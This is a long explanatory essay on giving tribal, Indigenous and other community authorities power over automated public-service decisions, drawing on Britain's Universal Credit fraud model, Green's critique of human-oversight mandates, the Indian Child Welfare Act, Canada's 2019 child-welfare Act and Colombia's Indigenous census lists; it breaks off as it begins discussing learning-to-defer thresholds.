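# Community and Indigenous authority over automated decisions in public services

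## Automated public decisions and the powers a community can hold over them

Public agencies use software to decide, or help decide, who receives a benefit, whom to investigate for fraud and which families a social worker visits. Some of this software applies rules that officials wrote in advance, such as denying a benefit to claimants with savings above a limit. Other systems use machine learning, which finds patterns in past cases and uses them to estimate something about a new one. The term "automated decision system" covers both kinds, including software that only supplies a score, flag or ranking for an official to act on.

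When a public agency automates decisions, the person who checks them is usually one of the agency's own officials. A less familiar arrangement gives certain decisions to a community authority, meaning a tribal court, village assembly, panel of elders or similar body with a right to decide for a defined community. That right may come from statute, an agreement with government or the community's own law. The arrangement connects the debate about whether people can supervise government algorithms at all with the debate about who has the right to govern Indigenous peoples.

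### From a claim to a decision

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a system simple enough to follow from end to end. Universal Credit is the main British benefit for working-age people on low incomes. A new claimant in urgent need can ask for an advance and repay it month by month. DWP paid out 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*

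A machine-learning model trained on historical benefits data estimates how likely each new request is to be fraudulent or incorrect. Requests that score as high risk go to a DWP employee, who reviews the available information and approves or declines them. DWP's public record of the tool, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes this human decision as the "ultimate safeguard" and says that the model makes no automated decisions.

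DWP mixes a control group of requests in with the high-risk ones, and the employee sees neither the risk rating nor that the model made the referral, according to DWP's fairness assessment of the *Universal Credit Advances Model*. This prevents employees from relying on the score, but also from questioning it. The model is about three times better than a control group at finding high-risk advances, according to a ministerial answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits*. The minister also said it was the only machine-learning model the department then had in live service at scale.

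However, the flag delays the payment before anyone has looked at the request. BBC's *Universal Credit* reported that DWP withholds the money until an official has dealt with the referral. For a person who asked for an advance because the rent was due, a week's hold is a kind of decision, whatever the official later concludes. DWP says it analyses the effect on payment times for legitimate requests.

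People can step in at several points along this path. Before the model runs, they choose the data, set the threshold for a high-risk score, and decide whether to use a model at all. The employee can approve a flagged request. After a refusal, the claimant can ask again, and DWP decides the main Universal Credit claim separately. A community authority would have to step in at one of these points, and the choice of point matters a good deal.

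### Power over a case and power over the system

An override replaces the system's output in one case. It helps that person but does not change the system. Civil Service World reported that DWP's own analysis found the model was more likely to refer non-UK nationals than UK nationals. An employee looking at one request cannot see or correct that pattern. Correcting it requires the power to decide whether the model may be used, or to stop it once it is in use.

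The table applies both kinds of power to the Universal Credit model. The examples are hypothetical because the official who decides these requests works for DWP.

| Power | Reach | What the holder could do | Must the agency follow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | One case | Give the employee a view on a flagged request | No |
| Change | One case | Replace a refusal with an approval | Yes |
| Decide | One case | Take the decision in the employee's place | Yes |
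| Approve | The system | Permit or refuse the model before first use | Yes, if use depends on approval |
| Suspend | The system | Stop referrals while someone investigates a fault | Yes |
| End | The system | Withdraw the model for good | Yes |

Words such as "approve" do not always mean that a community's power is binding. A panel may "approve" a system under an agreement that lets the minister go ahead regardless, in which case the panel has given advice. If the agency may lawfully proceed when the panel disagrees, the panel's power is advisory, however formal the meeting.

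Neither kind of power can replace the other. A body that can end the use of a model but cannot change decisions on individual requests can do little for someone whose rent is due on Friday. Reversing refusals one by one can help that person, but a body that cannot also end the model may spend years correcting the same error.

### The trouble with requiring a human reviewer

Most governments concerned about automated decisions have chosen a simpler remedy, requiring a person to check the output. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, collected 41 such policy documents, 23 of them laws or bills, and argued that the remedy fails.

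Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation does. These restrictions are easy to escape because, read literally, they don't apply when a person is even nominally involved, and in fields such as criminal justice and child welfare a person usually signs off already. Some of these laws let people demand human review afterwards, but people have to know about that right and can use it only after the harm has begun.

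Another fourteen documents rely on officials' discretion to depart from the algorithm's recommendations. Green argues that people are bad at knowing when to depart. They show automation bias, a tendency to go along with a machine and scrutinise less. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often depart from risk scores, but largely to detain people whom the tool would have released. But Green, whose evidence stops in 2022, also cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff caught many of a screening tool's errors.

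The remaining seven documents call for "meaningful" human input without defining it. Green identifies three elements in them: the reviewer should have the authority to disagree with the algorithm, understand it, and weigh all other relevant information. Reviewers in high-stakes settings usually have this authority already. Explanations of how an algorithm reached its output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong, and automation bias persists despite training and explicit instructions to verify the output.

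Green says that an ineffective requirement still reassures people, so agencies adopt tools they would otherwise have had to defend. His best example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But there is no reason to consult a score that may not alter any sentence, and if it may, the court's doubts about its accuracy still apply.

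Blame also moves down to the staff who use a system. After police in Detroit wrongly arrested a Black man on a false facial recognition match, the vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief and the vendors had put the system into use, and the chief had himself admitted that it was wrong 96 percent of the time.

DWP's design addresses part of this criticism, because employees cannot over-trust a rating they never see. Green suggests testing a milder version of the idea, in which people make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion. The rest of the criticism still applies, because calling the employee the ultimate safeguard places responsibility on someone who has no say over whether the model should exist.

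### Green's alternative, and whether it reaches a community authority

Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm before adopting it. In the first stage, the agency must show in writing that the use crosses no "red line" (some critics would ban predictive policing outright, for instance), and then consider how much individual discretion the decision needs and how far the algorithm deserves trust, given the stakes. A decision should stay wholly human if it needs much discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, and can be mostly automatic if it needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy. In mixed cases, people decide alone by default, and the algorithm is used only if tests show that it improves their decisions. Green wants those tests run in the laboratory, first with laypeople and then with practitioners, and he wants a plan for monitoring afterwards. He would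 also have the agency assume that human oversight does not work until it has evidence otherwise.

In the second stage, the agency publishes the justification and seeks approval from the public or "a democratically accountable body". His model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to report on a surveillance technology and get the city council's approval before using it. He proposes notice-and-comment for state and federal agencies. In this American procedure, an agency publishes a draft rule, takes comments and explains how the final rule responds to them.

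These two models confer different powers. The Cambridge council can refuse, and the department must comply. Under federal notice-and-comment, the agency decides, and a court may later review whether it took the comments seriously. Commenters therefore have an advisory role with some legal protection but no power to refuse, which is hard to reconcile with Green's own insistence on approval.

Green's proposal only partly supports community authority. He limits his criticism to human judgement at the moment when an algorithm produces a particular output, and he expressly excludes institutional ways of governing algorithms, such as people's councils. His evidence therefore doesn't count against a community body that approves or suspends a system, and his general argument that the important choice comes before adoption supports having one. But the bodies he has in mind answer to the general public,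 and he does not discuss Indigenous or tribal bodies. A First Nation or a tribe may be a small minority of the voters behind a city council or a legislature, and can lose every vote there even when the process is fully democratic. The term "democratically accountable body" could be stretched to cover an elected tribal council, but less easily an unelected panel of elders. In either case, the reason for going to that body instead of the city council has to come from outside his proposal.

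Green's evidence is also relevant to designing a community's power over individual cases. There is no obvious reason why elders who review a score should be less prone to automation bias than judges. If the findings carry over, a panel that decides a case without seeing the algorithm's score is a stronger design than one that receives the score and may change it. Green's own scheme supports the same conclusion for decisions that need much discretion and rely on a poor algorithm.

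### Why a community might be owed the decision

Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, gives a more general account of who may govern. He writes mainly about the power of online platforms and AI companies and does not discuss Indigenous peoples, but the structure of his argument applies here too. He argues that power over others must be justified in what it is used for, how it is used, and who uses it. Good results justify only the first of these, and a ruler who reaches sensible decisions by fair procedures may still have no right to rule.

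Lazar gives the example of Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions. The board's rulings often seem reasonable and its procedure impeccable, but it exists because the company chose to create it. An advisory panel that a welfare agency appoints, and can dissolve, is in much the same position. Lazar holds that authority has to come from the community subject to the power. He leaves open what to do when two communities are subject to it, a national electorate and a people within it. Indigenous claims offer one answer, which is that these peoples governed themselves before the state arrived and remained political communities afterward.

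The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, adopted by the General Assembly in 2007, is the broadest statement of Indigenous authority over public decisions. Article 3 recognises a right to self-determination, and Article 4 adds autonomy or self-government in internal and local affairs. Article 18 covers the rights of Indigenous peoples to participate in decisions through representatives they choose and to keep their own decision-making institutions. Article 19 requires states to consult in good faith to obtain free, prior and informed consent before adopting administrative measures that may affect Indigenous peoples. A new scoring system for benefits looks very much like such a measure, so Article 19 mainly concerns power over the system, while Articles 4 and 18 better support power over individual cases.

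Interpretations differ on whether Article 19 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples requires a state to obtain consent or only to seek it, and the wording allows either reading. James Anaya, then the UN special rapporteur on Indigenous rights, argued in 2009 that the article gives no general veto, though he also thought that consent matters more when the impact on the people concerned is greater. The Declaration is not a treaty, so it binds an agency only to the extent that domestic law incorporates it.

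Tribal sovereignty in the United States has a firmer legal basis. The Supreme Court described tribes as "domestic dependent nations" in 1831, and it treats their powers of self-government as inherent rather than granted by Congress. A tribal court that decides a member's case under tribal law is therefore exercising its own authority rather than acting for a state official. However, the Court lets Congress curtail those powers, and a tribe has a say over a federal benefit only if Congress provides one, as it did in 1996 when it allowed tribes to run their own cash-assistance programmes.

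In New Zealand, the argument for Māori authority over automated public decisions starts from the Treaty of Waitangi, which Māori chiefs and the British Crown signed in 1840 in English and Māori versions that differ in meaning. In the English text the chiefs ceded sovereignty, but in the Māori text they gave the Crown *kāwanatanga*, roughly governorship, and kept *tino rangatiratanga*, full chiefly authority, over their lands, villages and treasures. Under the Māori text, a welfare agency that consults Māori and then decides alone has taken for the Crown authority that the chiefs kept. Courts, however, have mostly given the treaty direct effect only where a statute refers to it. Present-day Māori governance frameworks aim to put the principle of retained authority into practice.

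Data rights are a further ground for community authority, though a narrower one than people often assume. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (2019) cover collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Under "Authority to Control", they assert collective and individual rights to consent to the collection and use of Indigenous data. The alliance's *CARE Directs Us Home* (2025) restates that the principles were originally meant to guide open data projects, and that a people's own local framework comes first where there is one. First Nations in Canada have such a framework in OCAP (ownership, control, access and possession). According to OpenCanada's *Canada Wants Sovereign AI. But Sovereign for Whom?*, permission to collect information for a health study or a public programme is not permission to train an AI system on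 it, and a Nation may decide that some information should never enter such a system.

Control over data gives a Nation power over what goes into a model, and in some circumstances could let it stop one. That power does not extend to decisions about individual people. A Nation could control every record it holds while an agency still scored its members from tax and housing data, and CARE has no rule for who decides when one of them is refused.

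These grounds are all claims of right. They are often made alongside a different, empirical claim, that local people know more about local lives and so decide more accurately. That may well be true in places, but it justifies much less community authority. If accuracy is the reason for involving a community, an agency can consult the elders and still decide for itself, and it can stop consulting them once it has a better model. A community with a right to decide keeps that right after a bad year of decisions, just as a national court keeps its jurisdiction after an appeal court reverses it. Bad decisions still harm the people who receive them, and Lazar allows that a grave and urgent threat can justify power that nobody authorised. A child in immediate danger might be such a case, but a backlog of benefit claims is not.

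### Whether equal treatment requires one rule

The natural objection is that two people in the same circumstances should get the same answer from their government. Suppose two neighbours apply for the same payment on the same facts. An official refuses one, and a community panel approves the other, because of her ancestry. Consistency is one of the main reasons for automating decisions, so an exception based on ancestry looks like a step back.

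Part of the reply is that the difference need not be one of ancestry. In *Morton v. Mancari* (1974), the US Supreme Court upheld the Bureau of Indian Affairs' hiring preference for members of federally recognised tribes, reasoning that membership was a political status, not a racial one. On that view, the neighbours differ as residents of two American states do. States set their own levels of cash assistance, and this is not generally thought to undermine the equality of citizens. The Māori text of the Treaty of Waitangi both preserves Māori chiefly authority and, in its third article, promises Māori the same rights as British subjects.

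A single rule can also treat people unequally. DWP applied one model to everybody, and it referred non-UK nationals more often. Green, drawing on the political scientist Michael Lipsky, describes officials who deal directly with the public as having two conflicting duties, to follow the same rule for everyone and to respond to the person in front of them. There is no objective balance between the two, so choosing a uniform rule is a judgment, and it matters who makes it.

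The reply works well for a tribe or an iwi (a Māori tribal nation) but much less well for a neighbourhood association. A residents' panel may have good arguments based on democracy or local knowledge, but it cannot appeal to prior sovereignty or a treaty. If it decides differently from a neighbouring panel, most of the objection still applies.

Community authority does not help a member who does not want the community's decision or who fares badly under it. The US Indian Civil Rights Act of 1968 requires tribal governments to respect equal protection and due process. Ten years later, in *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez*, the Supreme Court held that federal courts generally cannot hear suits to enforce the Act, except from people in detention. The case concerned a tribal rule that admitted the children of men who married outside the tribe but excluded the children of women who did. Under self-government,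 the tribe settles such disputes, and the person who loses sometimes cannot appeal elsewhere. Anyone designing a system that sends cases to a community authority therefore has to specify who counts as a member, whether members can decline, and where they can appeal.

### How much of the evidence concerns AI

A limited search in October 2026 found no deployed AI system with a rule that sends cases to an Indigenous or other community body for decision. Such a system may still exist, since the rule could be in an agreement or internal manual that doesn't appear in search engines. The search did find Colombia's SISBEN, a national survey for identifying who might qualify for social programmes. According to fAIr LAC, SISBEN classifies households with a machine-learning model, but the search found no confirmation that its cases go to an Indigenous authority.

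Recent writing about AI mostly calls for this kind of authority rather than reporting on its use. Park (2026), in *AI Governance Shaped by Indigenous Peoples*, summarises a September 2026 opinion piece calling for Indigenous peoples to have meaningful authority over how AI systems are developed and used. The closest practical evidence comes from fixed triggers, which send a case to another decision-maker when a stated fact is present, and from lists that a computer ranks for people to work through. These simpler systems can show whether a community body receives its cases, decides them and has its decisions obeyed, but not how well a trained model would judge which cases to hand over, a problem computer scientists study as "deferral".

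## Deciding which cases go to a community authority

A tribal court or village assembly can decide only the cases that reach it, so someone has to write a rule that selects those cases early enough for the community's decision to matter. Routing here means sending a case to a named decision-maker because it meets a stated rule. The most detailed examples are two child-welfare laws, in the United States and Canada, and Colombia's rules for subsidised health insurance. The North American laws set fixed conditions that social workers and courts apply by hand. Colombia's rule keeps people out of a computerised classification.

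### The parts of a routing rule

Suppose a housing department uses software to flag tenants who may lose their rent subsidy, and has agreed that a First Nation will decide its own members' cases. The agreement might require the department to send the case of any flagged tenant on the Nation's membership list to the Nation's housing committee within two days of the flag, with the reasons for the flag and a date for reply.

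That sentence specifies five things: the type of decision, the event that triggers the rule, the test of who belongs, the receiving body and the notice. Small changes to any of them can make the rule ineffective. If the rule covers ending a subsidy but not reducing one, the department can cut a subsidy to a dollar without telling the committee. If the trigger is the final letter to the tenant instead of the flag, the committee starts work after the department has decided. If the notice doesn't give reasons, the committee has to guess them.

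Software can identify the type of decision and the trigger for referral fairly easily, because the agency creates both in its ordinary work. The trigger may be a fact, such as the school absences that can bring a family before a community panel in Queensland, or a model's uncertainty about a case. It is harder to determine whether a person belongs to a community and which body should receive the case, because the answers depend on facts that the agency often doesn't have and may have no right to decide.

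### Testing who belongs

An agency has four main ways to find out whether someone belongs to a community. It can ask the person, look at where they live, trace their family, or check a membership list.

| Test | Whom it tends to miss | Whom it may wrongly include | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-identification | People who don't know of a tie, or fear reporting it | People with a family story but no recognised tie | The person's own account of their identity |
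| Residence | Members who live elsewhere | Neighbours who are not members | Little beyond an address already on file |
| Kinship | Children with an unnamed parent, and some adoptees | Descendants whom the community does not regard as its own | Details of relatives who have no part in the case |
| Certified membership | Newborns, and people whom the membership rules exclude | Few people, if the list is current | The membership list, or the names of people under review |

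Assigning cases by residence can lead to serious errors, even though residence seems the easiest test to automate. In *Mississippi Band of Choctaw Indians v. Holyfield* (1989), parents who lived on the Choctaw reservation had twins about 200 miles away and agreed to their adoption by a non-Native couple. The US Supreme Court held that the twins' legal home was the reservation, although they had never been there, so the tribal court had authority over the adoption. Software that relied on the hospital's address would have wrongly placed the twins outside that court's authority.

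Communities know that their members live in many places. Meadow Lake Tribal Council, acting for seven First Nations, notified all thirteen Canadian provinces and territories in May 2026 that it intended to exercise its own authority over child and family services, according to Indigenous Services Canada's *Indigenous child and family services legislation*. A rule that sent the council only cases with reserve addresses would be of little use to it, because the rule would leave out members who live elsewhere.

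Certified membership is the clearest test for deciding which cases go to a community authority, but the result depends heavily on who certifies it. US tribes set their own membership rules, which can leave out children whom others would include, as the Santa Clara Pueblo case showed. Canada also has a federal register under the Indian Act. After two generations in a row with one unregistered parent, a child is not entitled to registration, even if the First Nation regards the child as its own. In late 2025, Indigenous Services Canada's list of current issues included a bill on new registration entitlements and talks about this "second-generation cut-off". An agency that used the federal register to test membership would be applying the state's definition of the community, which would undermine the purpose of giving the community authority.

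Checking names against a community's membership list also exposes personal information. Either the community gives the agency its whole list, or the agency gives the community the names of everyone under review, including people who turn out not to be members. Cryptographic matching can limit the exchange to names that appear on both sides, but it handles misspellings and changed surnames poorly unless the two parties clean their records first.

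### The Indian Child Welfare Act

The US Congress passed the Indian Child Welfare Act (ICWA) in 1978, after surveys suggested that between a quarter and a third of Native children had been separated from their families. The Act covers foster care, the ending of parental rights, and adoption. It leaves out custody awards to a parent in a divorce and most placements that follow a juvenile offence.

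The Indian Child Welfare Act applies to an "Indian child", which the regulation reproduced in University of North Dakota's *Applicability and Verification* defines as an unmarried person under 18 who is either a member of an Indian tribe, or eligible for membership and the biological child of a member. The second category covers babies who have not been enrolled yet. The tribe alone decides who is a member, and a state court may not substitute its own view. Only federally recognised tribes count, so the Act does not cover a child whose tribe is recognised only by a state.

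Counsel Stack's *25 CFR § 23.107*, current to December 2025, requires state courts to ask every participant at the start of an emergency, voluntary or involuntary proceeding whether they know or have reason to know that the child is an Indian child, and to put the answers on the record. A home on a reservation or a parent's tribal identity card gives the court reason to know. If there is reason to know but no proof, the agency must work with the tribes concerned to verify membership, and the court treats the child as an Indian child until it finds otherwise. An automated system could treat doubtful cases the same way. A database field that offers only "yes" and "no" will tend to record unanswered questions as "no", so those cases never leave the agency.

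In an involuntary case, the party seeking foster care or the end of parental rights must then notify the tribe of the proceeding and its right to intervene. The notice must go by registered or certified mail with a return receipt, according to FindLaw. The court must wait at least ten days after the tribe receives notice before it holds a foster-care or termination hearing, and the tribe can have up to 20 more days to prepare if it asks. If nobody can identify or locate the tribe, the notice goes to the Bureau of Indian Affairs.

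The way a notice is delivered can affect how easily a tribe responds. In comments on the Bureau's earlier guidelines, four Native organisations (NICWA, NCAI, NARF and AAIA, 2014) objected to a provision that let people deliver the notice in person instead of mailing it. Notices delivered in person sometimes went to whichever representative or administrative assistant was present instead of the tribe's designated recipient, and the tribe then had trouble starting its response. The Bureau's 2016 rule allows personal or electronic delivery only in addition to mailing.

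The notice must also include enough family history for the tribe to check its rolls, including the names and birthplaces of grandparents if the sender knows them. A kinship test therefore reduces the family's privacy. A parent who voluntarily gives up a child and asks for anonymity gets some protection. According to FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 25. Indians § 25.23.107*, the court must keep the papers from the inquiry under seal and the tribe must keep what it receives confidential. Everyone responsible for checking whether the child is an Indian child must still do so.

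A tribe that receives a notice can intervene in the state case and be heard, but the state judge still decides. To decide the case, the tribe needs it transferred to its own court. (If the child lives on the reservation, the tribal court usually has exclusive authority from the start.) Either parent, an Indian custodian or the tribe can request a transfer when the case concerns foster care or ending parental rights. The state court must grant the request unless one of three obstacles applies.

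Either parent can stop a transfer by objecting, even a parent who has no connection with the tribe. This gives families a way out of the community's forum, but it also makes the tribe's power depend on the agreement of people who may be opposing each other in the case. The tribal court can also decline the transfer. A small tribe may have no judge available, and some have no court.

The most contested obstacle to transfer is "good cause", which the statute does not define. State judges have refused transfers because a case was well advanced, or because they thought the child had little contact with the tribe. The Bureau's rule, published in the Federal Register as *Indian Child Welfare Act Proceedings* (2016), bars judges from refusing because of the child's cultural ties, the likely effect on where the child will live, or a low opinion of tribal courts and services. A judge also may not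 refuse because the case is at a late stage if the tribe received its notice late. Parties can still argue other grounds, such as serious difficulty in bringing witnesses to a distant court.

The Supreme Court upheld the Act in *Haaland v. Brackeen* (2023) against claims that Congress had exceeded its powers. It did not decide whether the Act discriminates by race, because the challengers lacked standing to raise that claim. The Court therefore has not yet ruled directly on whether the argument from *Morton v. Mancari*, that tribal membership is a political status, applies to the Act.

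### Canada's notice rule and its route to decision-making power

Canada separated notice from decision-making power more sharply. *An Act respecting First Nations, Inuit and Métis children, youth and families* (2019) requires a child-welfare provider to notify an Indigenous governing body before taking any "significant measure" concerning a child of its community. A governing body is a council, government or other entity that an Indigenous people has authorised to act for it. The provider must give notice to the extent that doing so is consistent with the child's best interests, so the provider makes the first judgement about what those interests allow.

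Notice alone gives the governing body very little power. If the case goes to court, the body may make representations, but the Act gives party status only to the parent and the care provider. A US tribe that intervenes under ICWA is in a stronger position, even if the case is not transferred to tribal court.

Under the rule, a provider owes notice only to a governing body that has told the provider it acts for the child's community. Indigenous Services Canada's *First Nations, Inuit and Métis Section 12 contact list* had 51 entries in July 2026, in a country with more than 600 First Nations, and a listed body must still contact each provider. Bodies don't have to join the federal list, and provinces may keep their own, so the number of entries doesn't measure how many communities receive notices. No Alberta body appears on the federal list, for example, although six governing bodies there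 have child-welfare laws in force.

These lists cannot settle who speaks for a community either. The federal department says it does not confirm that the bodies on its list have their people's authority. The Northwest Territories asks for evidence of that authority, such as a board resolution, an approved motion or a referendum (Government of the Northwest Territories, *Indigenous Governing Bodies*). Manitoba gives its child-welfare agencies the names of bodies that have asked for notice (Government of Manitoba, *Information for Indigenous Governments*), so a First Nation does not have to write to every agency.

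Canada's notice contains much less personal information than the American one. It may include only what is necessary to explain the proposed measure, or what a coordination agreement requires. This protects families, but a governing body may not be able to tell from it whose child is involved. Indigenous Services Canada acknowledges the problem by urging agencies and governing bodies to learn the local rules on follow-up requests, so that they protect sensitive information without undue delay.

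Decision-making power comes from a separate part of the Act. A governing body can ask the federal and provincial governments for a coordination agreement, which covers matters such as emergency services and funding. Once an agreement is in place, the community's own child-welfare law has the force of federal law and overrides conflicting provincial law. The Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms still applies, and a provision of the community's law does not apply if its application would be contrary to the child's best interests. If two communities' laws conflict, the law of the community to which the child has stronger ties applies. That assessment takes into account where the child lives and what the child, the parent and the care provider want. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the whole Act in 2024.

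Governments can't block this simply by refusing to sign. If a year passes after the request and the governing body has made reasonable efforts to agree, its law gains the same force without an agreement. Tsq̓éscen' First Nation in British Columbia made its request on 20 December 2023, and its law came into force on 21 December 2024. Saugeen First Nation in Ontario waited a year and two days. In September 2026, Indigenous Services Canada still listed the agreement date for both as "To be determined". This is a good model for any routing agreement because it sets a fixed limit on how long an agency can hold up the community.

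However, a community with a law but no agreement may still lack funding, and the body that receives the cases needs staff to read them. Taykwa Tagamou Nation (TTN) in Ontario has had a request pending since 2024. In a letter to a tribunal, TTN and Georgina Island First Nation (TTN and GIFN, 2026) reported that Canada had changed its funding approach that month. Federal money for on-reserve services under coordination agreements would now follow the reforms of the government's general First Nations programme. The 2019 Act describes funding arrangements as "needs-based", and a standard programme formula may or may not meet a particular community's needs.

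By September 2026, 23 governing bodies had laws in force. MLT Aikins' *Quebec’s first tripartite coordination agreement through Bill C-92* reported more than 120 notices of intent and more than 80 requests. These totals count submissions rather than governing bodies, and a body like Meadow Lake Tribal Council files one in every province and territory.

### Whether the notice comes after the risk score

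In Allegheny County, the child-welfare tool that Green discussed scores calls to the abuse hotline, and a call screener considers the score when deciding whether to send an investigator. The score therefore appears before the decision to investigate, and this timing matters for routing cases to a community authority. Few Native families live in Allegheny, but the order of events would be much the same in any American county with such a tool.

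ICWA's federal duty to ask about tribal membership arises at the start of a court proceeding. By then, the score may have helped to cause an investigation, and that investigation may have produced the file on which the agency bases its petition. The tribe therefore enters the case after others have chosen what evidence to collect. ICWA lets parties examine documents filed with the court on which a decision may rest, but this right doesn't cover a score that was never filed. If the tool repeatedly flags a family and the agency visits them but never goes to court, the tribe may never learn about the family at all.

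The federal rules come too late to challenge a hotline score, but state law can start the process sooner. California's duty to inquire begins with the first contact, when the social worker must ask the person reporting the abuse whether the child may be an Indian child. The *ICWA Desk Reference* (2024), a manual for social workers, likewise covers ICWA notice in its chapter on intake. Asking this early puts the child's possible Indian status on record before anyone decides whether to investigate, though it does not give the tribe a decision to make.

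Canada's rule can also apply earlier, because a significant measure need not be a court case. The Act does not define the term, but the Northwest Territories reads it more broadly, and so does British Columbia, according to the Government of British Columbia's *Indigenous Governing Bodies for the purpose of providing notice under section 12*. A planned removal seems certain to qualify, but a decision to investigate is less clear, and a score that leads to no action probably doesn't count. In urgent cases, the agency gives notice after the measure and explains why it could not wait, according to the Government of the Northwest Territories' *Notice to Indigenous Governing Body prior to taking a Significant Measure*. High hotline scores are likely to coincide with these urgent cases.

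It seems better to record community membership at the call, then notify the community authority when the agency decides to investigate, and include the score if the agency used it. Notifying the authority of every scored call would be a mistake in most places. Many hotline reports are unfounded, and sending each one to a small community would tell a family's neighbours and relatives about allegations that an investigator might dismiss in a day. It would also overwhelm the authority with notices. Objections to the score itself should be handled through the power to approve or suspend the system.

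### Colombia's lists in place of a survey

Colombia avoids some of these problems by letting the community act first. It has a contributory health-insurance scheme for people who can pay and a subsidised one for those who cannot. Most people enter the subsidised scheme through Sisbén, the household survey. Indigenous people can enter through a census list (*listado censal*) that their own authority compiles.

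Ministerio de Salud y Protección Social's *Decreto 616 de 2022* (2022), which sets the current rules, exempts 18 groups from identification by Sisbén and names the body that lists each one. State agencies list most of them, such as children in care and victims of the armed conflict. Indigenous authorities list Indigenous communities, and the recognised leaders of Colombia's Roma communities list theirs. The Indigenous community also chooses the insurer. The authority's list of who belongs to the community replaces the calculation of who is poor, so the authority does not review a Sisbén result.

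The authority has real but narrow power, because it certifies membership and doesn't judge anyone's need. A member who qualifies for the contributory scheme, for instance through a formal job, has to join that scheme even if they are on the list. The Ministerio de Salud y Protección Social's *Resolución 5246 de 2016* (2016) also requires list-makers to verify each person's identity against the documents needed for enrolment, so a member without papers may be hard to list even if the authority knows them well.

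Ministerio de la Protección Social's *Proceso de Identificación, Afiliación y Traslado Comunidades Indígenas*, an open letter from about 2011, describes how Indigenous communities chose an insurer. The highest Indigenous authority gave a list of names to the municipality, which checked it against its own database and returned the names of people who had no insurance yet. A community assembly then chose an insurer, and the authority took the assembly's minutes and the list to that insurer, which had to provide care immediately. The minutes had the standing of a public act, and the mayor and the insurer had to accept them, which made the community's choice of insurer binding.

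The check matters most when a list differs from the Indigenous population certified by DANE, the national statistics office. The municipality must then verify and validate the list jointly with the traditional authority before individuals go into the insurance database. On paper, neither can do this alone, but the article has no rule for a deadlock, and in practice the party that controls the database has the advantage. This joint process needs a deadline or a third person who can break a tie.

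Indigenous authorities may also request the Sisbén survey for their communities, because Sisbén helps to select people for other social programmes. The request does not limit anyone's access to health care. A community can keep its own list for health insurance and still accept the state's classification where that brings in money.

These rules still appear to be in force. The decree left older provisions on Indigenous enrolment in place until the government consults the communities and issues new ones, so parts of the older procedure may also still apply. *Decreto No. 0182 del 25 de febrero de 2026* (2026) amended the same health code, but its title names other articles.

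### When a community disagrees about who may certify

Letting an authority make the list depends on knowing who the authority is. This was unclear in Túquerres, an Indigenous reserve in southern Colombia with about 5,300 families in five municipalities. In 2014, the Constitutional Court barred the Interior Ministry from registering the reserve's governor until there was a population census or census list and the community's traditional authorities and general assembly had clarified the election. The community needed a count to settle who governed it, but the health rules require a recognised authority to make the count.

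Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia T-312/19* (2019) describes how the problem came up again in the 2018 national census. AICO, a national Indigenous organisation, sent DANE the names of candidates for census-taker jobs in Túquerres. Two of the reserve's councils had approved the first list in February. The new governor, who took office in April, argued that the councils could not act in his place and that the work needed his approval. He accepted that the census-takers were members of the reserve, but he feared an undercount and wanted more of them, chosen by him.

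The case concerned DANE's census, not a health list, but the health rules compare a community's list with DANE's figures. A dispute over the census can therefore make those figures a less reliable check on the list. An agency in this position would do better to agree in advance on how the community settles such disputes than to pick the faction it finds easiest to work with, tempting as that will be. It would also do well to keep existing members insured until the dispute is settled.

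### How cases drop out along the way

Even a well-written rule loses cases at every step. Take 1,000 cases that a community authority has the right to decide, and suppose that the agency recognises 80% of them. It notifies the authority in time in 90% of the recognised cases, and the authority answers 70% of those notices with a decision. (These percentages are invented.) The agency recognises 800 cases and sends 720 notices in time, and the authority decides 504. About half of the cases reach a decision by the authority:

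0.80 × 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.504

Even if the authority answered every notice, it would decide only 72% of its cases, because the other 28% never reached it in time. None of the three rates looks alarming on its own, since an agency could truthfully report that it sends nine in ten notices on time, and the authority could report that it answers most of them. Under ICWA, the share of cases a tribe decides would be even lower, because its answer may only confirm membership, and a parent or judge can still stop the transfer.

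The 200 unrecognised cases are also the hardest to detect, because an agency that counts only from the cases it recognised will report that 63% reached a decision and leave these 200 out of its figures. The missing cases are unlikely to be a random sample. They will include the people whose ties to the community are hardest to document, such as children with an absent parent and families who moved to a city a generation ago. Finding them means checking a sample of the cases that the agency marked as "not a member".

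Colombia's lists remove the need for the notice and the reply, because the authority can name its members before anyone needs a doctor. People can still be left off a list, but the decree reduces the harm. An uninsured person who arrives at a hospital with neither a place on a list nor a Sisbén classification, and who doesn't qualify for the contributory scheme, is temporarily enrolled in the subsidised one. The person must request a Sisbén survey within five working days, and the municipality has four months to carry it out. An Indigenous patient left off a list by mistake therefore has to do some paperwork and go through the state's classification, but still gets treatment.

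## Calculating when to defer, and what happens while a case waits

Legal routing rules select cases by who the person is and what the agency proposes to do. Learning to defer, a technique from computer science, can look the same but selects cases by expected error. A model learns from past cases which new ones to decide and which to hand to someone else, whom researchers call the expert. An agency that wants software to share decisions with a community authority will probably come across this work early, but researchers have tested the technique mostly on benchmark data with simulated experts, not in public services.

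### When a model should hand over a case

The simplest way to divide decisions between a model and people is a confidence threshold. Engineers pick a number, say 85%, and the system passes a case to a person when the model's estimated chance of being right is below that number. The threshold does not depend on who receives the case.

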